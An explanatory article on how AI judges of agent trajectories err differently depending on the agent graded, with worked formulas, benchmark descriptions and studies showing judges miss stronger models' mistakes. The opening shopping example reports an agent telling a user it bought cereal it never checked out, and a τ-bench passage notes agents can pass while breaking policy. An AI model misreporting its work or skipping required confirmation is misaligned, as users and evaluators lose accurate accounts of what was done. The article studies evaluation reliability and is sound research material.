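# When an AI judge's error rates depend on which agent it is grading

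## What a judge of agent trajectories measures, and how its errors can depend on the agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database, to work through a task in steps. At each step it receives the result of its last action and chooses the next one. Human experts can decide whether the agent completed the task, but slowly and at some cost, and programmers have to write new automatic checks for each kind of task. Developers therefore often use a second language model, the judge, which receives a record of the attempt and returns a verdict of success or failure. They use the verdicts to rank agents, choose which version of a product to release and select training examples.

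*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping task that an AI judge graded incorrectly. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, a box of Cocoa Puffs, added it to the cart and told the user that it had found the cheapest cereal, but it never checked out. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o nonetheless returned "success", with the explanation that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

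A trajectory is the record of one agent's attempt at one task: its actions, tool calls, observations and final output. A judge may get all of it or only part. Some of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested received the agent's reasoning and actions plus a screenshot of the last page, while others received a text rendering of that page instead of the screenshot. To find out whether a verdict is right, one compares it with a reference label. In the cereal case, a human expert reviewed the screenshots and actions and labeled the attempt a failure.

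### Error rates and precision

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a failure, as with the cereal, or reject a success. The following invented counts are for an agent that attempts 200 tasks.

| | Success by reference label | Failure by reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 80 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of failed trajectories that the judge calls successful, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Most papers call it the false-positive rate. The false-rejection rate is the share of successful trajectories that the judge calls failed, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The judge's discrimination, *J*, is one minus the sum of these two rates, here 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70. Statisticians call it the Youden index. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge with a *J* of 0 accepts failures as often as successes, so its verdicts carry no information.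 Such a judge can still agree with most of the reference labels. For example, a judge that accepts everything agrees with 90% of the labels for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

Precision is a different quantity: the share of accepted trajectories that really were successes, in this example 90 of 110, or 82%. Lù and colleagues score judges mainly by precision, and for their purpose that makes sense. A developer who trains an agent on the attempts a judge accepted wants few failures among them. But precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. If *p* is the agent's success rate, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate, then

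precision = (1 − *r*)*p* / [(1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)].

When *p* falls, there are fewer successes to accept and more failures to accept wrongly, so precision falls even if *a* and *r* don't change. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses the same formula in a study of automatic scoring across different prompts. The next table adds a weaker agent B, which succeeds on 40 of its 200 tasks, and gives two possible outcomes for it.

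| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 10% | 82% |
| Agent B, same error rates | 36 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 20% | 10% | 53% |
| Agent B, same precision | 36 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 5% | 10% | 82% |

In the second row, the judge accepts both agents' failures at the same rate, yet its precision is 29 points lower for agent B. Anyone who saw only the precision figures might conclude that the judge was more lenient toward agent B. In the third row, precision is the same for both agents, but the judge accepts agent A's failures four times as often. Precision alone therefore can't show whether a judge's error rates differ between agents, so the error rates have to be compared directly.

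### Differential error

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI judges existed. *Misclassification in 2 X 2 Tables* (Bross, 1954) discusses surveys that classify people with a crude instrument because a better one costs too much. A large mental-health survey can rarely get a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent, so it uses a questionnaire with a cut-off score, which labels some healthy people as ill and some ill people as healthy. A judge of agents plays much the same role as the questionnaire and can also make errors in both directions.

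To compare groups, we need to know whether the instrument errs equally in each. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, defines misclassification as non-differential when its probability is the same in both groups, and differential when it is not. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) traces the distinction to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues on estimates of relative risk, and applies it to judges, with agents as the groups. A judge's error is non-differential if its error rates are the same for every agent in the comparison, and differential if they are not.

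Vaccine studies show how much a difference in error rates between groups can matter. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a test that missed the same share of infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and gave no false positives, left the estimated effect of the vaccine within about 3% of the truth. A test that caught 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated pushed the estimated odds ratio 9% too high, which makes a vaccine look weaker than it is. Swapping the two figures pushed it 4% too low. Someone who knew only that the test was about 95% sensitive could not have told which way the estimate was biased. False positives can cause even more bias. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a paper on medical screening, attributes most of the bias in a comparison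 of two proportions to false positives, especially to the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates.

Hiding the agent's name from the judge removes favouritism towards a name, but it cannot make the error rates equal. An agent's false-acceptance rate is the average, over that agent's own failures, of the judge's chance of accepting each one. Freezing and blinding the judge may fix that chance for every possible trajectory, but each agent still has a different set of failures. Suppose one agent tends to fail by leaving the right cereal in the cart with a cheerful closing message, and another by getting stuck on an error page. A judge that accepts half of the first kind of failure and none of the second will have very different error rates for the two agents, even with their names hidden. In Li's coding data, the judge's prompt contains the name of the software repository, the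 reported problem and the proposed code change, but nothing about who wrote the change. Any difference between agents must therefore come through the code or from errors in the reference labels, which are a separate problem.

### Same task, same label

Error rates can also differ between agents because agents fail at different tasks, and some tasks are harder to judge. Imagine a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of failures on tasks with an easily checked outcome and 50% of failures on other tasks, whichever agent made the attempt. If agent A fails 10 of the easily checked tasks and 40 of the others, the judge will on average accept 1 + 20 = 21 of its 50 failures, or 42%. If agent B fails 60 of the easily checked tasks and 40 of the others, the judge will on average accept 6 + 20 = 26 of its 100 failures, or 26%. The 16-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks each agent fails.

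Li therefore distinguishes two senses of differential error. In the first, which Li calls marginal, the judge's overall error rates differ between agents, whatever the reason. In the second, the judge's chance of accepting a trajectory depends on the agent even when the task and the reference label are held fixed. Neither implies the other. The example above has the first without the second. A judge can also show the second without the first if it is lenient towards an agent on half the tasks and equally harsh on the other half, since its overall error rates for that agent may then be similar to those for other agents.

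A judge's overall error rates on two agents determine how far off a judged comparison between them is, whatever the source of the errors. But those rates can be misleading about whether something in stronger agents' output makes a judge more likely to accept their failures, because strong and weak agents fail on different tasks.

The within-task contrast isolates the second sense. It uses every task that the agent and at least one other agent failed. For each task, it takes the judge's verdict on this agent's trajectory (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and subtracts the share of the other agents' failed trajectories that the judge accepted. It then averages the differences, giving each task equal weight. For example, imagine three such tasks. On the first, the judge accepts the agent's failure and one of four failures by other agents, a difference of +0.75. On the second, it rejects the agent's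 failure and accepts two of four by others, a difference of −0.50. On the third, it accepts the agent's failure and one of two by others, a difference of +0.50. The average is +0.25, so the judge accepts this agent's failures 25 percentage points more often, on average, than other agents' failures on the same tasks.

The same calculation on successful trajectories shows whether the judge recognises an agent's successes more or less often than those of its peers. Subtracting the contrast for failures from the contrast for successes gives a within-task contrast in *J*, the judge's ability to tell an agent's successes from its failures. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Li shuffles the agents' identities 9,999 times among trajectories that share a task and a label, and checks how often the shuffled data vary between agents at least as much as the real data.

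The contrast depends on which other agents are in the data, so +10 points in one collection of agents does not mean the same as +10 points in another. It does not cover tasks that only one agent failed. Two failures on the same task can also be very different. One agent may be a single click short of success and the other nowhere near it, but both are labeled "failure". A positive contrast therefore shows that the difference lies in the trajectories but does not identify it. Any mistakes in the reference labels also affect the contrast.

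### Where the reference labels come from

Most of the evidence on agents rests on a few public benchmarks, each with its own idea of success.

AgentRewardBench uses expert labels for 1,302 trajectories, which Lù and colleagues collected from agents built on four language models. The agents worked on 351 web tasks, ranging from online shopping to office software. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset that a second expert also labelled, the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. For roughly one in ten of those trajectories, then, whether a judge counts as wrong depends on which expert's label is used.

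For coding agents, the label usually comes from software tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and the report and has to write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the problem. Some tests, which the agent never sees, fail before a correct fix and pass after it. Others check that the patch has broken nothing else. An attempt counts as a success only if both sets pass. These tests can be unfair, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. For one problem, a patch could pass the tests only by printing a warning with exact wording that the report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the problems, three developers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Even so, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in the screened set were flawed,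 and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the tag "Flawed".

In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, while it looks up and changes database records for a shop or an airline under a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever saves the most money, and wants to know both amounts. The attempt succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome, in which the bottle's return is the only change, and the agent's replies contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The benchmark does not grade the rest of the conversation, so, as Yao and colleagues note, an agent that breaks the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm can still pass.

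Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets the simulated customer act too. It adds a telecoms setting in which the agent may have to talk a customer through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. A run there succeeds if the final state passes preset checks, for instance that the phone has service. Other τ² tasks can combine a database comparison with checks on what the agent told the customer or which actions took place.

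A judge's "error" on any of these benchmarks is a disagreement with the benchmark's label. If a judge enforces the shop's policy and the label doesn't take that policy into account, the judge will be counted wrong for being strict.

### Li's study of frozen judges

Li's September 2026 paper, which uses AgentRewardBench, SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench, is the broadest single source on the problem. Li examines the practice of running the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks, having the same judge grade both, and releasing the new version if it scores better. Li asks how often this leads to a different decision than the reference labels would, whether measuring the judge's errors on the old version can correct the comparison, and how much labelling work a judge saves.

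The largest part of the study concerns code. Li took 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all run on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model issue commands to a computer. SWE-bench uses this program for its "Bash Only" leaderboard so that models compete in the same environment. The submissions differ in the model and sometimes in its settings or the version of the program. Each was graded on the same 250 problems, and Li chose 20 pairs of old and new submissions in advance. For customer service, Li used recorded τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 tasks four times. For the web tasks, Li analysed verdicts that Lù and colleagues had released from 15 evaluators, one of them rule-based, and made no new judge calls.

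Four models judged the code and the conversations: GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. For code, they saw only the problem and the patch, without the tests or the steps that led to the patch. For customer service, they saw the policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls, and their instructions required the agent to have followed the policy. Claude stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of the 8,750 patches, so the main coding analysis uses only the other three judges.

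Li also ran a randomised experiment on whether the agent's closing message sways a judge, and later added eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 problems. Li wrote down the main hypotheses in a private repository before sending the main batch of judge requests, and logged many later changes. The code and the individual verdicts are also private. Li had prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but they had not yet labelled any, so the results for code still depended entirely on the tests.

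## How unequal error rates distort a ranking, in theory

The success rate that a judge reports for an agent, *q*, mixes the successes it recognises with the failures it wrongly accepts. With *p* for the true success rate and *a* and *r* for the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, as before,

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + *Jp*,

because *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*. An agent that failed every task would still score *a*, and each point of true success adds only *J* points to that.

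Most of this section uses the same two invented agents, A and B. A succeeds on 50% of its tasks and B on 45%. The judge rejects 10% of each agent's successes, but accepts 20% of A's failures and 40% of B's.

| | True success | False acceptance | False rejection | *J* | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 55% |
| Agent B | 45% | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 62.5% |

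A is 5 points better, and the judge puts B 7.5 points ahead.

Both scores are too high here, but that isn't always the case. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates agents whose true success rate is below *a*/(*a* + *r*) and underrates those above it. This threshold is 67% with the judge's error rates for agent A and 80% with its error rates for agent B.

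### The judged difference between two agents

If the judge had the same error rates on A's trajectories as on B's, accepting 40% of failures and rejecting 10% of successes, A would score 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 65% and B would score 62.5%. The order would be right, but a *J* of 0.50 would halve the true 5-point gap to 2.5 points. The judge actually accepts only 20% of A's failures. Because A fails half its tasks, this lowers its score by 10 points and puts it 7.5 points behind B.

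The same two steps work for any pair:

*q*(A) − *q*(B) = *J*(B) × [*p*(A) − *p*(B)] + *d*,

where

*d* = [*a*(A) − *a*(B)] × [1 − *p*(A)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(A)] × *p*(A).

The judged difference equals the true difference multiplied by *J*, plus a differential term *d* that comes from the unequal error rates. Li writes this decomposition for an old and a new version of an agent, with the old version as B. Starting from A's error rates instead shrinks the true difference to 3.5 points and makes the differential term −11, which again adds up to −7.5.

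When the error rates are equal, *d* is zero and only the shrinkage remains. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter that preserves the true difference but scales it by *J*. It concludes that developers comparing models should choose the judge with the highest *J*, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is (*J* + 1)/2. The paper lists as a limitation that this argument assumes stable error rates across the models being compared. Without that assumption, a judge with a higher *J* can be the worse choice. For example, a much poorer judge might accept 40% of failures and reject 30% of successes, whichever agent made the attempt. Its *J* is only 0.30, but it ranks the agents correctly, scoring A at 55% and B at 53.5%. Detecting that 1.5-point gap, however, takes a great many tasks.

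If *J*(B) is positive, the judge reverses the order exactly when *d* has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than *J*(B) times that difference. In the example, *d* is −10 points and *J*(B) times the true difference is +2.5 points, so the judge reverses the order.

Agents with similar true success rates are the easiest to misrank, because *d* does not shrink along with the true difference. In the next table, agent A stays the same and B's true success rate varies. The last column gives the false-acceptance rate for B at which the judge would score the two agents equally, and a higher rate reverses their order.

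| True success of B | A's true lead | False acceptance for B at which the scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1 point | 21.4% |
| 45% | 5 points | 26.4% |
| 40% | 10 points | 31.7% |
| 30% | 20 points | 40.0% |

A's one-point lead disappears if the judge accepts 21.4% of B's failures instead of 20%, while a 20-point lead disappears only if the judge accepts B's failures at twice the rate it accepts A's. Adding tasks reduces the random error around the judged difference but does not change *d*. If the unequal error rates reverse the order, a large enough evaluation will therefore show the wrong order with high statistical confidence.

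### Signed errors

Crayton writes the same result in a form that is easier to apply to each agent separately. An agent's signed error is its judged success rate minus its true one, *a*(1 − *p*) − *rp*. False acceptances raise it and false rejections lower it. The comparison error, meaning the judged difference minus the true difference, is one agent's signed error minus the other's. A's signed error is +5 points and B's is +17.5, so the comparison error is −12.5 points, which turns A's true lead of 5 points into a judged deficit of 7.5.

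Equal error rates produce equal signed errors only if the agents' success rates are also equal. If the judge had A's error rates for both agents and B succeeded on only 20% of tasks, the signed errors would be +5 points for A and +14 for B, and a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 21. Unequal error rates can still give the correct gap if the signed errors happen to match.

Crayton's data compare prompts rather than agents, but they show how an overall accuracy figure can hide unequal error rates. Six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 out of 1 on 288 responses. However, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (1 error in 38 responses) to 33.3% under another (7 in 21). Crayton's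 test could not rule out equal rates.

A matched comparison gives better evidence. On the same 300 combinations of model and question, switching from one prompt to another raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the scorer's grading and by 2.3 points under the reference rater's. The reference rater is itself a language model. The increase was 7.0 points larger under the scorer's grading (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

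### Leniency toward the stronger or the weaker agent

Unequal error rates can also make equally good agents look different. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed on 50% of tasks. The judge rejects 10% of each version's successes, but it accepts 30% of the old version's failures and 45% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's mistakes look more plausible. It then scores the old version at 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 60% and the new one at 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 67.5%. A team that looked only at these scores would wrongly conclude that the new version was 7.5 points better.

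If the new version really is better, such leniency adds to its apparent lead, but doesn't necessarily make the lead too large, because the ordinary shrinkage reduces it. If the new version succeeds on 60% of tasks, a true gain of 10 points, a judge with equal error rates would report a gain of 6. A judge that accepts 35% of the new version's failures would report 8, which is closer to the true gain, and one that accepts 45% would report 12, which is too high.

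If *J* is positive and the judge recognises successes equally well for both agents, extra acceptance of the stronger agent's failures can't reverse its true lead, because both parts of the judged difference have the same sign. It does exaggerate real improvements and produce false ones. Extra acceptance of the weaker agent's failures shrinks the stronger agent's measured lead and, if large enough, reverses it. So evidence that judges are more lenient toward strong agents would mainly be a reason to distrust reported improvements, and would not by itself show that the rankings are reversed.

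### Reversal through the mix of tasks

Differences in the mix of tasks, which can by themselves make a judge's overall error rates unequal, can also reverse a comparison. Li's fourth proposition supposes that each task has its own error rates, the same for both versions. On tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, the judge is then equally likely to accept either attempt, so these tasks cancel out on average. What remains is

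judged difference = (gained tasks × their average *J* − lost tasks × their average *J*) / all tasks,

where a gained task is one that only the new version solves and a lost task is one that only the old version solves.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and the new version gains 10 and loses 5, so its success rate rises by 5 points. If *J* is 0.50 on all of these, the judge will on average report a gain of 2.5 points. But suppose the gained tasks are hard to judge, with a *J* of 0.30, and the lost tasks are easy, with a *J* of 0.80. The expected judged difference is then (3 − 4)/100, a loss of 1 point. The judge has reversed the order even though it is no more lenient toward one version than the other.

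Newly solved tasks could plausibly be harder to judge, since an agent's latest successes may well be on its more difficult tasks. The formula also implies that a judge's average *J* can be a poor guide to how much the judge shrinks the apparent difference between two versions. A judge may grade accurately on the many tasks where the versions do equally well, yet barely distinguish success from failure on the few where they differ.

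### When the judge is weaker than the agents

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a ranking can reverse completely. They call the judge's signed error "judge bias". If judge bias were the same for every model, the ranking would not change, but judge bias can depend strongly on the model.

In their example, the judge is a classifier, a program that answers questions with two possible answers, and its answers serve as the answer key for better classifiers. Suppose the better ones get right every question the judge gets right, plus some others. For example, the judge might be right on 80 of 100 questions, model X on 85 and model Y on 90. X agrees with the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer, so X scores 95. Y agrees with the judge on 80 + 10 questions and scores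 90. A model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the best model always comes last.

The assumption has some support in real data. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a better classifier mostly gets right whatever a worse one gets right. They illustrate the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the key, 84% of which are correct. They graded Claude Sonnet and fictitious improved versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. They also graded ten leading models with Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, and this scrambled the ranking without fully reversing it.

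A judge of agent trajectories usually doesn't have to solve the task itself and mark every other solution wrong. It can often recognise a success that it could not have produced. The proof therefore shows what can happen, and the mechanism applies to the extent that a judge rejects whatever it would have done differently.

In this example the judge agrees with the true answers on 80 questions out of 100 for each model, yet its *J* is below zero for both, because it accepts all of their failures and rejects some of their successes. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the reference labels a share *g* of the time can overstate or understate a model's success rate by as much as 1 − *g*. Without further information, one can therefore only trust the order of two models whose true success rates differ by more than 2(1 − *g*). For a judge with 85% agreement, that is 30 points.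 For two models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on each of them. This is the worst case, in which every mistake on one model raises its score and every mistake on the other lowers it. Real mistakes will partly cancel, but one can't work out by how much from the agreement rate alone.

### Why one shared correction keeps the wrong order

If the error rates are known, one can turn *q* = *a* + *Jp* around to recover the true success rate:

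corrected rate = (*q* − *a*)/*J*.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. They estimate *a* and *r* on a calibration set, a sample with both human labels and judge verdicts, and then correct the judged success rate on the unlabelled test data.

Lee and colleagues' proof that this removes the bias under a shift in the data assumes that the judge accepts successes at the same rate in the calibration set as in the test data, and likewise failures. The success rate itself may differ, which is an advantage over some other methods that also need it to stay the same. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but they acknowledge in the appendix that differences in response length, style or type of prompt may violate it.

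If the correction for agents A and B uses the average of their error rates, the false-acceptance rate is 30%, the false-rejection rate is 10% and *J* is 0.60.

| | Judged | Corrected with the averaged rates | Corrected with the agent's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55% | 41.7% | 50% |
| Agent B | 62.5% | 54.2% | 45% |
| A minus B | −7.5 points | −12.5 points | +5 points |

The shared correction leaves B in front and makes the gap larger. Each agent's own error rates recover the truth.

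No choice of shared rates with a positive *J* could have done better on the order. The correction subtracts the same *a* from both scores, which leaves the gap between them alone, and then divides both by the same *J*:

corrected difference = [*q*(A) − *q*(B)]/*J*.

Dividing the gap between two agents by a positive number below 1 widens the gap without changing its sign, so correcting every agent with the same error rates spreads out their scores but keeps their order. (Cutting off corrected rates below 0% or above 100% can create ties.) Lee and colleagues report that their method improved the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. That improvement can't have come from using one set of error rates for all the models. They built a separate set of labelled comparisons for each model.

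If the error rates are equal, the judged gap is *J* times the true gap, and dividing by *J* restores the true gap. Otherwise, the division also enlarges the differential term. Li shows that applying the judge's error rates on the old version to the new one removes the shrinkage from the comparison error and leaves exactly *d*/*J*. For the two equally good versions, the judged gain was 7.5 points, and correcting it with the old version's rates raises it to 0.075/0.60, or 12.5 points.

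Correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates helps when the agents are far apart and their error rates are nearly equal. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 40%, with false-acceptance rates of 20% and 22% and a false-rejection rate of 10% for both. The judge's scores differ by 26.8 points. Correcting both with the weaker agent's rates gives a gap of 39.4 points, close to the true 40, but the uncorrected scores already ranked the agents correctly. When two agents are close, the judge's errors shrink the true gap by only a small amount, so the correction restores little. It also enlarges the part of the gap caused by unequal error rates, and this effect outweighs the first.

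### Fiedler's test on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that uses shared error rates to recover the true gap from the judged gap has to multiply by 1/*J*, as this formula does. Fiedler also ran an experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

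In biology, Gemma got 76.6% of answers correct and Qwen got 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0 (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

Most of this came from false rejection. The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's, while it accepted their wrong answers at similar rates, 65% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen. So unequal leniency toward failures, the main subject of the following sections, is only one way a ranking can be reversed.

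Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model worked perfectly in the invented example but failed in the biology comparison. The estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The judge's *J* for Gemma was only 0.09, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error about elevenfold. Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels on each model's answers and gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. It got the sign right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

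The mathematics case is less dramatic but perhaps more worrying. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero, so a check for equal *J* would not have flagged a problem. The judge still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

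Fiedler proposes reporting *J* for each model, and the difference in *J*, as warning signs, and says that a difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction. It is not sufficient because different error rates can produce the same *J*. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of one agent's failures and rejects 20% of its successes, but accepts 40% of another agent's failures and rejects none of its successes. *J* is 0.60 for both agents, yet if both succeed half the time, the judge will score them at 50% and 70%.

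### The exact bias of a transported correction

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the bias for each agent separately. Let *a*₀, *r*₀ and *J*₀ be the judge's error rates and discrimination on the calibration set, and *a*, *r* and *p* the values for the agent being scored. As the samples grow, the corrected success rate approaches the true rate plus

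bias = [*p*(*r*₀ − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(*a* − *a*₀)]/*J*₀.

With the averaged rates from the example, the bias is 0.50 × (0.20 − 0.30)/0.60 = −8.3 points for agent A and 0.55 × (0.40 − 0.30)/0.60 = +9.2 points for agent B. The corrected order is wrong when the weaker agent's bias exceeds the stronger agent's by more than the true gap. Here the biases differ by 17.5 points and the true gap is 5, so the corrected order is wrong.

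The agent's own error rates determine its judged success rate, *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*. Substituting this into the correction formula with *a*₀ and *J*₀, then subtracting *p*, gives the expression above for the bias. The bias is zero only if the bracket is zero, which requires either equal error rates or differences that cancel.

The theorem assumes that the judge's chance of accepting a trajectory depends only on whether it succeeded and on its relevant features, such as its length or the kind of task, and not on which agent produced it. Ameur and colleagues show that the bias then arises only if the judge is more accurate on some kinds of trajectory than on others and the agent produces those kinds in different proportions from the calibration set. For example, if a judge misses more errors in long trajectories, it will score an agent too high when that agent's failures tend to be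 longer than those in the calibration set.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and gave the correction the exact error rates for the calibration data, to avoid noise from estimating them. The largest bias was still 24.5 points, and the correction did not recover the true ranking in any of 250 runs. They built the simulated agents to differ in their trajectories, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how often real agents differ that much.

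Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make its errors either less or more frequent. If the calls are independent for a given trajectory, a majority vote over an odd number of calls (three or more) moves the chance of a correct verdict further from one half. A trajectory that the judge gets right 80% of the time is then graded correctly more often, and one that it gets right 30% of the time is graded correctly less often. The effect on a comparison therefore depends on how the errors are spread over trajectories.

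In the first case for agents A and B, the judge has a 40% chance of accepting each of B's failures, a 20% chance of accepting each of A's, and a 10% chance of rejecting each success by either agent. A majority of three calls would accept 35.2% of B's failures and 10.4% of A's. A would then score 53.8% and B 63.1%, so B's false lead would grow from 7.5 to 9.3 points. With very many calls, the false lead would disappear, because each error rate is below one half and the majority would almost always be right.

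But the 40% may be an average. Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of accepting half of B's failures, the convincing ones, and a 10% chance of accepting the others. With enough calls, a majority vote would accept nearly all of the convincing failures and nearly none of the rest, for a false-acceptance rate of 50%. It would make almost no errors on A, which would get its true score of 50%. B would score about 72.5%, and its false lead would triple to 22.5 points.

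## Experiments on whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect

The examples so far used an invented judge that accepted some agents' failures more readily than others'. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real judges do this, and found that they miss far more of strong models' mistakes than of weak models'.

The experiment used GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered every question 64 times and judged a sample of the answers from all 15 models. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that mostly test reasoning about short passages. A judge saw the question and the full worked solution but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and then returned "correct" or "incorrect". The reference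 label depended only on whether the final answer matched the key.

The comparison holds the task and the label fixed, as the within-task contrast does. To measure how well mistakes were detected, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per model, and they averaged the results over eight such draws.

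On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its *J* for that model would be at most 0.17. The same trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge.

The effect on correct answers was much smaller. Most judges already accepted more than 70% of them, and the share rose towards 100% as the answering model got stronger. Both trends favour the stronger model. But a high false-acceptance rate adds little to the score of a model that rarely fails. If a strong model fails 10% of its tasks and the judge accepts 83% of those failures, its score rises by 8.3 points. If another model fails half its tasks and the judge accepts 32% of those failures, its score rises by 16 points. Leniency towards strong models therefore inflates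 their scores most on benchmarks where they still fail often.

### Could wrong labels or family resemblance explain it?

Errors in the answer key could produce a similar pattern. If the key is wrong, a strong model will often give the correct answer and be marked wrong, and a judge that accepts its solution will be right. A weak model's answer to the same problem, if marked wrong, is more likely to be actually wrong. Matching the problems doesn't remove this effect and may increase it, because even the strongest model appears to fail problems with a wrong key. Key errors are unlikely to explain everything. At least half of the matched problems would need a wrong key to account for the whole 51-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues also rechecked apparent mismatches with several programs and two language models, which should have caught most correct answers in an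 unusual format.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. This effect may well have widened the gap for that pair, but judges from other families showed the same trend with capability.

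### The difficulty of the problem

Zhou and colleagues also rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Judges recognised correct solutions more often on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The reason seems to be that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour he needs to return. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a similar mistake in its own working in 39.1% of its false rejections,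 according to an analysis using GPT-4.1-mini.

This is a milder version of what happens in Dorner and colleagues' proof, where the judge marks down every answer that differs from its own. It can also disadvantage the stronger agent in an ordinary evaluation if the tasks only that agent solves are hard.

### Coherent and surface errors

Zhou and colleagues attribute judges' leniency towards strong models to the kind of mistakes those models make. A weak model's wrong solution often contains a visible slip, such as a contradiction. A strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

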